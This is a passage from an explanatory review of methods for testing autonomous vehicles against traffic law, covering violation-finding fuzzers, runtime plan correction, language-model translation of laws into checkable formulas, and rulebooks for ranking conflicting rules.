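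In one merging test, Apollo was stationary and another vehicle was approaching on the main road. The testers calculated that Apollo could merge safely if the other vehicle was at least 59.5 metres from the merging point. The vehicle was 90 metres away and there was enough free road ahead, but Apollo waited until the vehicle reached the merging point, then pulled out and hit its side. Random testing would be unlikely to choose that combination of distances.

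The result also weakens one of the method's assumptions. Li and colleagues argue that software that passes the most critical tests will also pass the easier ones. Apollo crashed in a test with 30 metres more room than it needed, so testing only the boundary could have missed the fault. Li and colleagues found it by running a whole grid of distances. They also found serious defects in Autoware and in the simple driving programs that come with the CARLA and LGSVL simulators.

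### Newer searches using the same rules

Other tools use LawBreaker's formulas but vary different parts of the scene. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) leaves the traffic unchanged and moves bins, benches, trees and other roadside objects, following official placement rules such as a minimum distance from the road. Apollo still broke 15 of the 24 testable rules. In most cases it hesitated or failed to move, but one arrangement of bins overloaded its perception module, and it mistook a red light for green. LawBreaker could not have found this fault because it gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects.

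*ROMAN* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to generate scenarios and gives more weight to serious violations. A language model scores each violation from 0 to 4 for severity and for how often it occurs, and the weight is the product of the two scores divided by 4. A traffic police officer, two developers and two test engineers reviewed the weights. The tool found violations of all 81 clauses in its set of Chinese rules. At intersections of two-way roads, LawBreaker missed 8 of these and ABLE, another successor to LawBreaker, missed 3. The 81 clauses are probably more like LawBreaker's 82 targets than 81 separate provisions of the law.

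High-risk violations made up 18.25% of the new tool's results, 15.5% of ABLE's and 1.75% of LawBreaker's. For a developer who wants to see the worst failures first, the new tool is a large improvement on LawBreaker and a modest one on ABLE.

*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a violation as entering a forbidden region under certain conditions. At a red light, for example, the region begins at the stop line. The fuzzer scores a scenario by how much of the area the car can currently reach is forbidden. If the car can reach 60 square metres of road and 15 of them are forbidden, the score is 0.25. The fuzzer then adds or changes other vehicles to leave the car less room outside the forbidden region. It also shares promising scenarios between similar rules, such as several parking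 restrictions near crosswalks.

In tests of Apollo 7.0 on ten Chinese and American rules, this tool, SLaFE, found violations of all ten within the three-hour limit per rule. VioHawk, an earlier tool based on regions, found nine, ABLE found three and LawBreaker two. SLaFE needed 2 minutes 35 seconds for the yellow-light rule, compared with 24 minutes 12 seconds for LawBreaker. These times are not quite comparable, because SLaFE searches for several violations together and Liu and colleagues count only the time since it found the previous one. SLaFE's time for a rule therefore excludes work that it did earlier for other rules.

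Regions work particularly well for lane-marking rules, because the road beyond a double yellow line is a region. SLaFE has a symbol for double yellow lines, but none of the ten rules uses it.

Carmakers may find these searches hard to adopt. Practitioners consulted by Song and colleagues found one such fuzzer promising, but many of their scenarios are recordings of real drives, which they can't freely change. They could still check those recordings against the rules, since that requires only the trace.

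### Correcting the car while it drives

*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) adds a program between Apollo's planning and control modules to prevent violations during a drive. The program combines the planned trajectory with the predicted traffic and signals into a trace of the next few seconds, then computes the robustness value of LawBreaker's formulas on that trace. If the value is below a chosen threshold, it changes the plan before the control module receives it.

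The program finds the earliest moment when the value drops below the threshold. It then calculates how strongly each quantity, such as speed or position, affects the value at that moment, and changes the one that affects it most. Ordinary minimums and maximums don't work well in this calculation because they can switch abruptly from one quantity to another, so the program replaces them with smooth approximations.

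In the paper's example, a car plans to cross the stop line just as the light turns red. Six seconds into the plan, it is 8.15 metres from the line, and the robustness value is 6.15, below the example's threshold of 10. The program moves the planned position back by 7.7 metres, which raises the value to 13.85. A shift of 3.85 metres would have been enough, but the program moves the car twice as far because the stop line and the junction are at the same distance and it attributes half of the effect to each.

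The rest of the plan stays the same. In the corrected plan, the car covers 3.3 metres in one two-second interval and 16.6 metres in the next, and still crosses on red. The method relies on Apollo to keep making new plans, and the program can correct each one.

The researchers took three scenarios in which Apollo 7.0 tended to violate Article 38 and replayed them 100 times for each setting. They tried 13 thresholds between 0 and 1.2, and the middle column below gives the best result.

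| Situation | Passes, Apollo alone | Passes, best threshold | Passes, threshold of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined junction | 40 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 43 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the program changed between 4% and 8% of Apollo's plans. At 1.0 it changed between 17% and 52%, many of them unnecessarily, and the results got worse. The improvement at the T-junction was small because traffic was heavy and Apollo sometimes issued a stop command, which overrides the planned trajectory. The checks were fast enough, taking less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12.

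The large gains at the other two junctions should be treated with some caution. Apollo failed there because it hesitated at green lights, and the correction made it go. But the duty to go at green comes from LawBreaker's formula, not from Article 38. A mistaken formula produces a false alarm in a test, but in a moving car it can make a cautious vehicle enter a junction. The program also can't correct for a pedestrian the perception module has not detected.

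Apollo had broken 14 rules in the earlier tests. The program could enforce seven of them, including the one on lane changes. Sun and colleagues say it could not enforce the other seven because the simulator lacked the necessary support. For example, the program can send a command to turn on the fog lights, but the simulated car has none.

*FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, treats such corrections as a last resort because they are hard for people to understand and fix only the current plan. It instead repairs the driving strategy after a violation. The program finds the moment of the violation and a near miss shortly before it, and gives pictures of both to a language model. The model writes a short, readable rule for future drives, such as slowing to 30 km/h in a junction if an obstacle is within 20 metres. Each repair took up to 15 minutes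 and cost about $0.08. A developer can read such a rule and reject it before the car uses it, which is a clear advantage over changing trajectories on the road.

### What each kind of test misses

The table compares LawBreaker's 24 testable rules with the plain distance test for illegal lines. It assumes that each drive contains no other violation.

| What the car does | LawBreaker's rules | Distance test |
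|---|---|---|
| Runs a red light at an empty junction | Fail | Pass |
| Changes lanes without signalling | Fail | Pass |
| Turns left and drives on along the yellow line | Pass | Fail |
| Scrapes along a curb | Pass | Fail |
| Turns from a junction directly into the oncoming lane | Pass | Pass if the car never touches a line |
| Waits at a green light with nobody in the way | Fail, although the law permits it | Pass |
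| Crosses a double yellow line where the law permits it | Pass | Fail, although the law permits it |

A whole traffic code covers far more behaviour than the distance test, and most of its rules don't involve the position of the lines. But each added rule has its own limits and variables, which a tester has to check before trusting a verdict. The distance test's results are easier to interpret because it has one formula and a short list of known faults.

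A tester could use both. LawBreaker's language could include the signed distance to the nearest illegal line as a variable, computed from the map like the others. The distance formula would then run on any map, and its exceptions could use the existing variables for turns and junctions.

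## Can language models write the checks, and how is a translation verified?

Sun and colleagues wrote LawBreaker's formulas by hand, and every new country or amendment requires more manual work. Language models can now draft such formulas, or ordinary program code, from the text of a law. The drafts often run without errors but may not match the law.

The translator, whether a person or a model, has to parse the traffic rule, map its terms to quantities in the trace and the road map, write a formula or program, and run it on recorded drives. Errors can occur at any of these steps.

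### One rule about a solid white line

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* tests a language model on 20 rules about solid white lines, taken from German court decisions. One rule forbids drivers on a road with such a line from using the oncoming lane to overtake.

In parsing this rule, the model identified overtaking as the action and use of the oncoming lane as the method. A worse parse could drop the method and ban overtaking altogether, although another of the 20 rules allows it if the car keeps off the line and leaves enough distance to others. The model also listed background facts, including that a solid white line separates opposing traffic. That is true here but not in general, because another rule in the set lets drivers cross a solid line that marks the edge of the road.

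The next step is to map the rule's terms to the trace. The model's Prolog rule applies if the car is driving in its own lane and overtakes by using the oncoming one. If a program checks this frame by frame and assigns the car to the lane that contains its centre, the car is never in both lanes at once, so the program never flags an overtaking car. If the program instead counts every lane that the bounding box touches, it flags the car while it straddles the line but not once it is completely across.

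A temporal formula could avoid this problem and still be wrong. For example, a programmer might write "always, if the car moves into the oncoming lane, the line it crosses is not solid". This formula passes a car that pulls out across a broken line and is still in the oncoming lane when the solid line begins, even though another of the court rules requires the driver to break off the manoeuvre at that point.

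Even a correct formula can give a wrong result when it runs. Suppose the trace stores headings in degrees and the program reads them as radians. A car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane and heading 2° off the lane's direction, would then appear to be 0.9 metres over the line. The bug has no effect at exactly 0°, so a test with a perfectly straight drive would not reveal it.

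### Choosing from a list of checks

One way to limit these errors is to have the model choose from checks that people have already written. *TARGET* (Deng, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to fill in a form for each traffic rule, with entries for the road type, lane marking, signs, other road users and required behaviour. In three separate prompts, GPT-4 drafts the form, compares the draft with the rule, and replaces non-standard terms, for example changing "go straight" to the listed term "go forward". The tool then builds a matching scenario in CARLA and runs a hand-written function that checks for the required behaviour.

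The researchers tried this on 98 rules from the Texas driver handbook. The model filled in 71 forms without error after the first prompt, 73 after a second prompt asked it to check its own work, and 90 after a third prompt standardised the vocabulary. The simulator supported 54 of the rules. The tool generated 217 scenarios from these and found about 700 problems in four driving systems, including rule violations, collisions and failures to reach the destination.

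The form has entries for solid and broken lines, and "keep lane" is one of the required behaviours. But the function for "keep lane" only checks that the car doesn't change to another lane, so a car that clips a double yellow line with one corner would probably pass. With this design, the model can neither introduce nor correct mistakes in the geometry.

TR2MTL, a 2024 system by Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, has a language model write the formula itself, in metric temporal logic. According to *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, the system prompts the model to reason step by step, involves a person, and achieves strong accuracy on a collection of traffic rules.

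### LawSentry

In *Facilitating Logical Flaw Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems Through LLM-Empowered Oracle Generation*, Huang, Dai and colleagues present LawSentry, which generates complete test oracles as program code. It uses a language model first to formalise a law and then to write code that calls functions from a shared library. It generated 55 oracles from the laws of four countries and regions. The oracles run in LGSVL and CARLA, and they detected traffic violations with 95.5% accuracy.

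The 95.5% figure is presumably the share of correct verdicts on test drives. It can't be the share of correct oracles, since 52 out of 55 would be 94.5% and 53 would be 96.4%. If it does count verdicts, its meaning depends on how many of the drives contained a violation. If only 4.5% did, an oracle that never reported a violation would also score 95.5%. Separate rates for false alarms and missed violations would be more informative.

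The paper compares LawSentry with a language model without LawSentry's prompts and with an older learning-based tool. It reports gains of 44.0% in the share of oracles that run and 54.0 to 61.6% in detection accuracy. The alternatives were 34 to 42% accurate if the accuracy gains are percentage points, or about 59 to 62% accurate if they are relative improvements. The gain is large either way, and it appeared with GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models.

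The oracles also revealed seven previously unknown flaws in Apollo 7.0 and seven in Apollo 8.0. These flaws are useful evidence because a developer can replay the drive and judge each one without trusting the oracle. A count of violations alone is weaker evidence, because a mistranslated rule can produce violations too. For example, Liu and colleagues also used language models to translate their ten traffic rules, and their fuzzer found violations of all ten.

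For a lane-marking rule, how much the model has to write would depend largely on the function library. If the library includes the signed distance to a line of a given type, the model only has to add the legal exceptions. Otherwise, the model also has to write the geometry, and could make mistakes such as measuring only from the corners of the car.

### Twenty German rules and three prompts

The test on German court rules used GPT-4.1 with three prompts. The first gave the model 19 worked examples in ordinary English, and the second gave them in a restricted English similar to Logical English. The third contained no examples but told the model to parse the rule, describe the traffic scene, write the Prolog and explain it. The model translated 12 of the 20 rules correctly with the first prompt, 11 with the second and 15 with the third. Four rules were correct with the third prompt but not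 the first, and one was correct with the first but not the third, so the third prompt's lead over the first could be due to chance.

Some errors were simple. For a rule about a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left, the ordinary-English prompt produced "and" instead of "or". Other errors were harder to avoid. Drivers must not start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, but no prompt produced a translation that linked the ban to the narrow lane.

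A correct translation isn't necessarily usable. With two of the prompts, the model correctly translated a rule that drivers may cross the line "only in exceptional cases", but a program still can't determine which cases are exceptional. The model could also add terms to the list of 60 it was given. If nobody writes code to compute a new term from the trace, the check either stops with an error or never reports a violation.

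### Provisions that do not apply

With a whole traffic code, the model also has to identify where each provision applies. Jian and colleagues divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which of 227 scenario features each one concerned. Without help, the model found about 96% of the correct features, but only 19% of the features it picked were correct. For example, it often matched provisions that mention traffic lights to crosswalks, even when the text specified none. The researchers then trained a short prompt for each feature, which raised the share of correct picks to 76%, and the model still found almost as many of the correct features.

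In a test, this kind of error causes false alarms, such as applying a rule for centre lines to the edge of the road.

Jian and colleagues then had the model write out the resulting driving requirements and compared them with requirements that people had derived. Two of their three measures count shared words or word pairs, which is a weak test of legal meaning. For example, "must cross the solid line" scores 0.91 out of 1 for shared words against "must not cross the solid line". The researchers evaluate bans and duties separately, which should expose some reversals like this.

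### Translation into signal temporal logic

Models also make mistakes when the requirement already contains exact numbers. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to translate engineering requirements into signal temporal logic. The model calls separate tools to do arithmetic and convert units and durations, so it doesn't have to calculate that 10,000 feet is 3,048 metres. Their benchmark has 28,880 examples in English and Chinese, covering cars, aircraft, robots and other machines.

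| Model | English, exact match | Chinese, exact match | English, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 47% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 27% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 27% | 53% |

The first two columns count formulas that matched the reference answer. For the last column, people judged whether the formulas had the right meaning in 100 random cases. Claude's score doubled there because many of its formulas expressed the requirement correctly in a different form. Comparing formulas with a single reference can therefore make a model look much worse than it is.

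Even so, only 56% of ReasonSTL's formulas for the English cases had the right basic structure, ignoring names and numbers, so arithmetic was not its main problem.

The benchmark distinguishes states, such as being above a limit, from events, such as going from below the limit to above it. The words "rises above" count as an event only if the requirement explicitly describes such a change. A lane-marking rule needs the same distinction, because a car that turns out of a junction straight into the oncoming lane is on the wrong side without having crossed the line.

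Stronger models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so error rates are probably lower now. But a developer still has to find the remaining errors, and confirming that a translation runs without problems doesn't show where they are.

### Equivalence checking and model checking

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, verify a formula by comparing it with a second description of the same rule. Their example is a Chinese rule against changing lanes several times in a row. They interpret it as a ban on two lane changes in the same direction within 10 seconds and write this in metric temporal logic.

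They also describe the rule as a state machine with five states for the car: in its lane with no recent change, crossing to the left, recently moved left, crossing to the right, and recently moved right. If the car starts to cross left while still in the "recently moved left" state, the machine reports a violation.

Equivalence checking searches for a drive on which the formula and the state machine disagree. The researchers used a program called TLC, which tries every possible sequence of movements up to a chosen length. With the length set to 25 seconds, in steps of 1 second, TLC went through 16,666,625 states and found no disagreement.

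Model checking uses the same exhaustive search to test whether the formula has certain properties. The researchers chose three:

- Two lane changes in the same direction less than 10 seconds apart are a violation.
- Three in a row are two violations.
- A change to the left, then right, then left again is not a violation.

They then tried a simpler formula, which only prohibited a car from crossing to the left twice within 10 seconds. It wrongly failed the left-right-left drive, and both methods detected the error.

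Equivalence checking would also have found the loophole in the driveway exception described earlier. One version of that formula let a car be over the line if it reached a driveway within 3 seconds. The other required it to stay over the line until it got there. At one frame per second, the two versions disagree on a three-frame trace in which the car is over the line, then back in the lane, then in the driveway. If each frame records only whether the car is over the line and whether it is in a driveway, there are 4³ = 64 possible three-frame traces, so a program can easily try them all.

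Both methods are good at catching wrong operators, misplaced brackets and forgotten sequences of events. They don't detect a misreading of the law that affects both descriptions. The researchers acknowledge that the state machine itself may be inaccurate. The 10-second limit appears in both descriptions, so comparing them can't show whether it is right. Both methods also miss errors in the geometry, because the search starts from statements such as "the car is crossing to the left" and doesn't calculate them from positions.

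A language model could write the second description with little effort, but it may repeat its own mistakes. In the German test, the three prompts produced both correct and incorrect translations for ten rules, so comparing the translations should flag those rules for review. For another three rules, all the translations were wrong, and a comparison would miss any rule whose translations were all wrong in the same way.

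### Testing on labelled traces

A labelled trace is a drive with a known verdict. Running the check on it tests the map data, geometry and formula together, so it can reveal an error from any step of the translation. The German court rules suggest a small set of such drives:

| Drive | Correct verdict | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Overtakes through the oncoming lane across a solid line | Fail | A term that is never true |
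| Overtakes within its own lane, clear of the line and other road users | Pass | A ban on all overtaking |
| Drives across a solid line at the edge of the road | Pass | Treating every solid line as a centre line |
| Pulls out across a broken line and stays out after it becomes solid | Fail | Checking the line only at the moment of crossing |
| Bodywork projects over the centre line, tyres do not | Fail | Measuring only the tyres |

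Each drive should also have variants with different headings, speeds and frame rates, to expose errors such as the mix-up between degrees and radians.

Labelled traces can reveal only the errors they trigger. A set of traces without driveways cannot test the driveway exception, but an exhaustive search would cover it if the formula included it.

### Review by lawyers

Lawyers can notice when a formula correctly implements the wrong rule. The German regulation bans driving over the line, which seems to refer to the wheels, but under one of the court rules, neither the bodywork nor the cargo may project over a solid centre line. A developer who translated only the regulation could easily draw the box around the tyres, and an equivalence check would not reveal the mistake. Another court rule allows properly stowed cargo to project if keeping it inside the line would endanger traffic on the right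 and letting it project would not endanger oncoming traffic. Someone who knows the case law is much more likely to notice if this exception is missing.

A readable format such as Logical English makes such a review easier. In *You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road*, Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026) used the language model Llama 3.3 to translate the Highway Code's junction rules into Logical English. The translated rules varied slightly from run to run with a general prompt, and were more consistent when the prompt included one worked example. Because the output can change between runs, lawyers should review a saved version of the translation, and developers should have any regenerated version reviewed again.

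In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) split complicated legal text into small statements before extracting the rules. A reviewer could then compare the translation with the law one statement at a time.

Lawyers are less likely to find errors in the code behind a term. The phrase "driving on" in the Prolog rule for overtaking looks harmless, but the verdict depends on how the program assigns a car to a lane. When Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues formalised part of the German road traffic act, they encountered the general difficulty of making a rule mean the same in the system as it does in law. They call this the congruence problem in *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving* (2023). A lawyer and an engineer could address part of the problem by watching borderline drives together and comparing their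 verdicts with the program's.

### Reference answers are also interpretations

All these methods compare a translation with something that people wrote or judged. Deng and colleagues, for example, wrote their own reference answers for the Texas rules and settled differences by discussion. A high score means that the translation agrees with the researchers, who may have misread the law or chosen one of several reasonable readings.

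An experiment with speed limits shows how far such readings can differ. Greg Conti and Woodrow Hartzog presented it at a Stanford conference, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The team gave 52 programmers the recorded speeds from an hour-long commute and asked each to write a program that issued tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every measurement above the limit, according to the University of Oxford's *Strict-ish liability?*. The programmers had to decide for themselves whether to treat a continuous stretch of speeding as one offence or many.

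The Chinese lane-change example has the same weakness. The simpler formula was wrong because it failed a car that moved left, right and left again within 10 seconds. Wan, Wang and colleagues consider that manoeuvre lawful under this rule, but someone else could reasonably read a ban on repeated lane changes as forbidding it.

Reference answers are still useful despite this objection, because many translations are wrong under any reasonable reading of the rule. For instance, a translation is wrong if it uses "and" instead of "or" for a lane's permitted directions, or if it produces a check that passes every overtaking car. The German court rules are also a stronger reference than a research team's own interpretation, although researchers still had to translate them into English and judge the model's output.

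For disputed cases, several lawyers could label the same drives independently, without seeing the program's verdict. A label they agree on can count as the correct answer. If they disagree, the tester should keep the drive and mark it as disputed, so that choosing a side doesn't affect a program's score. Labeling drives should be easier for lawyers than agreeing on a formula, since they only have to decide whether a particular car broke the law.

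## What should a specification say when rules conflict or must be broken?

Suppose a lorry has broken down on a Californian road with a double yellow line. The oncoming lane is empty, and no signs direct traffic around the lorry. The state's line rule has no exception for this case, so a car that obeys it has to wait behind the lorry. A test that checks only this rule passes a car that waits indefinitely and fails one that carefully drives around. If the test also requires the car to reach its destination, no car can meet both requirements until the lorry moves.

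Waiting can also do harm. In *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, Wu and Lyu (2026) cite news reports of robotaxis that blocked ambulances in San Francisco and Austin. They describe software that must make way for an ambulance, keep its distance from other vehicles and never cross a double yellow line. In a narrow lane, there may be no manoeuvre that satisfies all three rules. A planner that treats them as hard limits then finds no solution and stops, which is the worst outcome for the ambulance.

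A programmer could write an exception for each such situation, but there are far too many combinations to list. The alternative is to specify which rule takes priority.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used to handle conflicting rules. A rulebook is a set of driving rules with a priority order. Each drive gets a violation score for each rule. The score is zero if the drive obeys the rule and increases as the violation gets worse.

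The size of the score matters because the car may have to break the rule. If a speeding rule scores every violation as 1, a car that must exceed the limit has no reason to exceed it only slightly or briefly. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess.

For the lorry, suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the lorry takes up the 2.7 metres nearest the curb. A car 2 metres wide should keep 0.8 metres away from it. These are invented scores for three possible drives:

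| Drive | Collision | Delay (s) | Clearance missing (m) | Depth over the line (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the lorry leaves | 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross with wide clearance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Cross with narrow clearance | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Under a rulebook, drive A is at least as good as drive B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly than B, A breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly than B.

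Suppose avoiding a collision ranks above avoiding delay, which ranks above both keeping clearance and staying inside the line. Both crossings are then better than waiting, but neither is better than the other, because the rulebook doesn't rank clearance against the line. This order is deliberately partial, so that whoever builds the planner can choose. The car crosses wide if they put clearance first and narrow if they put the line first. If the line is ranked above delay, the car waits.

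Censi and colleagues ran a similar comparison in which the car had barely enough room to pass a stationary vehicle without leaving its lane. The planned path stayed inside the lane and passed too close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked above clearance, but crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked first.

### Weighted sums and strict priority

Many planners weight rules instead of ranking them. They multiply each violation score by a weight, add up the results and choose the drive with the lowest total. Suppose a collision adds 1,000 points, each second of delay 0.1, each metre of missing clearance 6 and each metre over the line 4. Waiting then scores 60 points, the wide crossing 8 and the narrow one 9, so the car crosses wide. Ranking the rules strictly in the order collision, delay, clearance, line gives the same result.

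The two methods differ once the numbers change:

| Situation | Weighted sum | Strict order, delay above the line | Strict order, line above delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lorry leaves after 10 minutes | Cross wide | Cross wide | Wait |
| The lorry leaves after 30 seconds | Wait | Cross wide | Wait |
| The lorry leaves after 3 hours, and the car can only scrape past it | Scrape past | Wait | Wait |

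With the weighted sum, the car waits out any delay of up to 80 seconds, which seems sensible. Under the strict order that ranks avoiding delay above obeying the line, it would cross a double yellow line to save one second. But the weighted sum fails badly in the last row. Waiting three hours adds 1,080 points, while scraping past adds about 1,010, so a long enough delay outweighs a collision. Raising the weight for collisions only increases the delay needed for this to happen.

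In all three rows, the comparison assumes that the planner knows when the lorry will leave. A real car has to guess.

A strict order can also let a trivial difference on a higher rule outweigh a large difference on a lower one. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* gives an example with two drives, where lower scores are better. The first scores 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower one, while the second scores 3.006 and 2. Strict priority selects the first drive because its score on the higher rule is 0.001 lower.

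### Strict priority with rounded scores

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* keeps the strict order but sorts each score into a few intervals, so that small differences no longer count. The paper's main example is also a broken-down vehicle. Collision ranks first, progress second and staying in the lane third. The planner combines the interval numbers into a single cost:

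cost = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

The lane number is at most 3, so even the worst lane violation carries a smaller penalty than one step of lost progress. The lane and progress penalties add up to at most 27, which is less than the penalty for one collision. A car that passes the vehicle and returns to its lane gets a total penalty of 5, compared with 20 for one that stays in its lane and makes little progress, and 48 for one that collides.

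The usual robustness value measures only how far the car crosses the lane marking at the worst point, so the paper's measure adds a term for how long the violation lasts. The planner can then choose returning to the lane over staying outside it.

For the car to wait out short delays, the rule itself must set a threshold, such as "no more than 60 seconds of delay". Rounding doesn't fix the 30-second case, because only a score of exactly zero counts as no violation.

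In a larger test, the planner applied 12 rules to 1,750 traffic scenarios. It took 0.38 seconds per plan on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the standard method, which optimises one rule after another. The standard method also found no solution in 51.3% of scenarios. The planner's average time is still almost twice its time step of 0.2 seconds.

The 12-rule order would probably leave the car behind the lorry, because it ranks staying in the lane sixth, below avoiding collisions and making way for ambulances but above keeping to the schedule. This reverses the order in the paper's own example of the broken-down vehicle. The lane rule also ignores markings. It treats the lane as a strip 4 metres wide, so it penalises crossing a dashed line as heavily as crossing a double yellow one.

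### ScenicRules and human preferences

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with 19 rules and 227 types of scenario, 27 of which come from Californian collision reports. The rules are in ranked groups, so a user can change the order without reconsidering every pair of rules. For example, a user can rank progress above the rules about the road for an ambulance on duty.

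Three of the rules concern the car's position on the road:

- The drivable-area rule measures how much of the car is off the road, and adds the squared distance once the whole car has left it.
- The correct-side rule adds up the area of the car that is on the wrong side in each frame.
- The lane-keeping rule counts the frames in which the car is not entirely inside its lane.

The correct-side rule would catch a car that turns from a junction directly into the oncoming lane, a violation the box test can miss. It would also penalise lawful overtaking across a broken line, because the rule applies regardless of the marking.

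Chang and colleagues compared their default order with human judgements of pairs of drives in 92 scenarios. The rulebook agreed with the majority preference in 80.9% of cases, which is close to the limit, since a typical annotator agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time. Agreement also depended on the details of the rules. When the correct-side rule checked only the centre of the car instead of its whole outline, 69 of the rulebook's preferences changed and agreement fell by 2 percentage points.

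The default order ranks the road rules above progress, so it too would keep the car behind the lorry. But the comparison left out the progress rule because the data didn't support it, so it doesn't show whether people would want the car to wait. Their preference also wouldn't determine what the law permits.

Chang and colleagues then tested two simple driving programs, which broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of drives, depending on the program and the set of scenarios. The benchmark's ranking is more informative than this count, because one violation could be a collision with a pedestrian and another a slightly small gap to a parked car. In one scenario, the same program hit an oncoming car in one run and swerved off the road to avoid it in another, which a pass-or-fail test would record as equal failures.

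### Relaxing the rules as little as possible

Wu and Lyu object that a fixed order can't adapt to the situation. They divide the rules into ones the car may never break and ones that are negotiable. If no plan satisfies every rule, the planner looks for the plan that breaks the negotiable rules by the smallest total amount.

In the lorry example, suppose the rules on reaching the destination, clearance and the line are all negotiable. The wide crossing breaks the line rule by 2.0 metres. The narrow crossing breaks it by 1.5 metres and the clearance rule by 0.5, also a total of 2.0. If waiting leaves the car 40 metres short of its destination, it breaks the destination rule by 40. The method therefore rejects waiting but scores the two crossings equally, because each extra metre of clearance puts the car a metre further over the line.

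Wu and Lyu anticipate such ties with a further step, in which the planner estimates the risk to each road user from the probability of a collision, its severity and the person's vulnerability. It discards a plan if another plan lowers at least one of these risks without raising any of the others. It then chooses the remaining plan that is closest to what the car would normally do. Preferring normal driving is also a priority, though a less visible one than a ranked list.

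They tried the method in two simulated situations. In one, a car waits at a red light while an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. The smallest rule violation was to edge into the emergency lane, which left the car in danger. After the risk step, the car accelerated and moved further into that lane. The example shows that the smallest violation isn't always the safest. In the other situation, a pedestrian starts to cross in front of the car while an ambulance approaches from behind. In both situations, the car could never leave the drivable area, even to make way for the ambulance. Two situations can't show how often the method works, and neither included a double yellow line.

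*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a more permissive planner from the truck software company Torc Robotics, which uses four tiers of rules with very different weights. Staying within the road boundary is in the top tier with avoiding collisions, but the planner can still cross the boundary if it accepts a large penalty. According to the paper, a large enough benefit in a lower tier can outweigh a violation in a higher one, as with any weighted sum. The planner is fast, with a median of 28 milliseconds per plan. In 150 recorded scenarios, it obeyed the safety and traffic rules about as well as the human drivers overall, but it stayed on the drivable surface 2.1 percentage points less often.

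| Design | Method | Lane or line rule | Road boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* | Strict order with rounded scores | Sixth of 12 rules, the same for every marking | Part of the lane rule |
| Chang and colleagues | Ranked groups that users can reorder | Correct side ranks above progress by default | Ranks above progress by default |
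| Wu and Lyu | Smallest total violation, then a comparison of risks | Emergency-lane rule is negotiable | Never broken |
| Hajieghrary and colleagues | Weighted tiers | No rule for lane markings | Top tier, but the car can cross it |

None of the four distinguishes a double yellow line from a dashed one in its experiments, so a developer would have to add the marking types from the map before using any of them for the lorry case.

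### Who decides the order?

In another experiment by Censi and colleagues, two vehicles, one in each lane, suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car driving at 9.5 m/s, too close for it to stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic. The second order therefore reduced the car's blame but led to a faster impact. A manufacturer has an obvious financial interest in that order, while the people in both vehicles have an interest in the first.

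Censi and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't make such choices. They want national or global regulations to set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate, with manufacturers setting the rest. They expect that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen ranked groups. They put human safety at the top and consider the order of the other groups open to discussion.

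A regulator could publish a partial order of the rules, and a manufacturer could then refine it in three ways: rank two rules that the regulator left unranked, merge rules of equal rank into one score, or add new rules at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a preference settled by the original order. For example, if the regulator ranks staying within the line above avoiding delay, none of these refinements will make the car cross the line to save time.

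In the lorry's case, a legislature has the strongest claim to decide, because only a change in the law would make the crossing lawful. Britain's legislation already settles this conflict by allowing drivers to pass a stationary vehicle when that is safe and necessary. A regulator can act faster and could set numbers, such as how long a car must wait first. A manufacturer knows best what its car can do safely, but its rulebook is company policy and can't create a legal exception. The survey *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus on how far automated cars should follow prioritised rules.

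A single official list of priorities would need careful drafting. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark, generates questions about conflicting traffic rules using a fixed list of nine priorities. Road markings come sixth, below traffic lights and signs, and "emergency exceptions" come last. If the order is taken literally, an emergency exception could never override a road marking, even though exceptions exist to override other rules.

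### Does a ranked list license lawbreaking?

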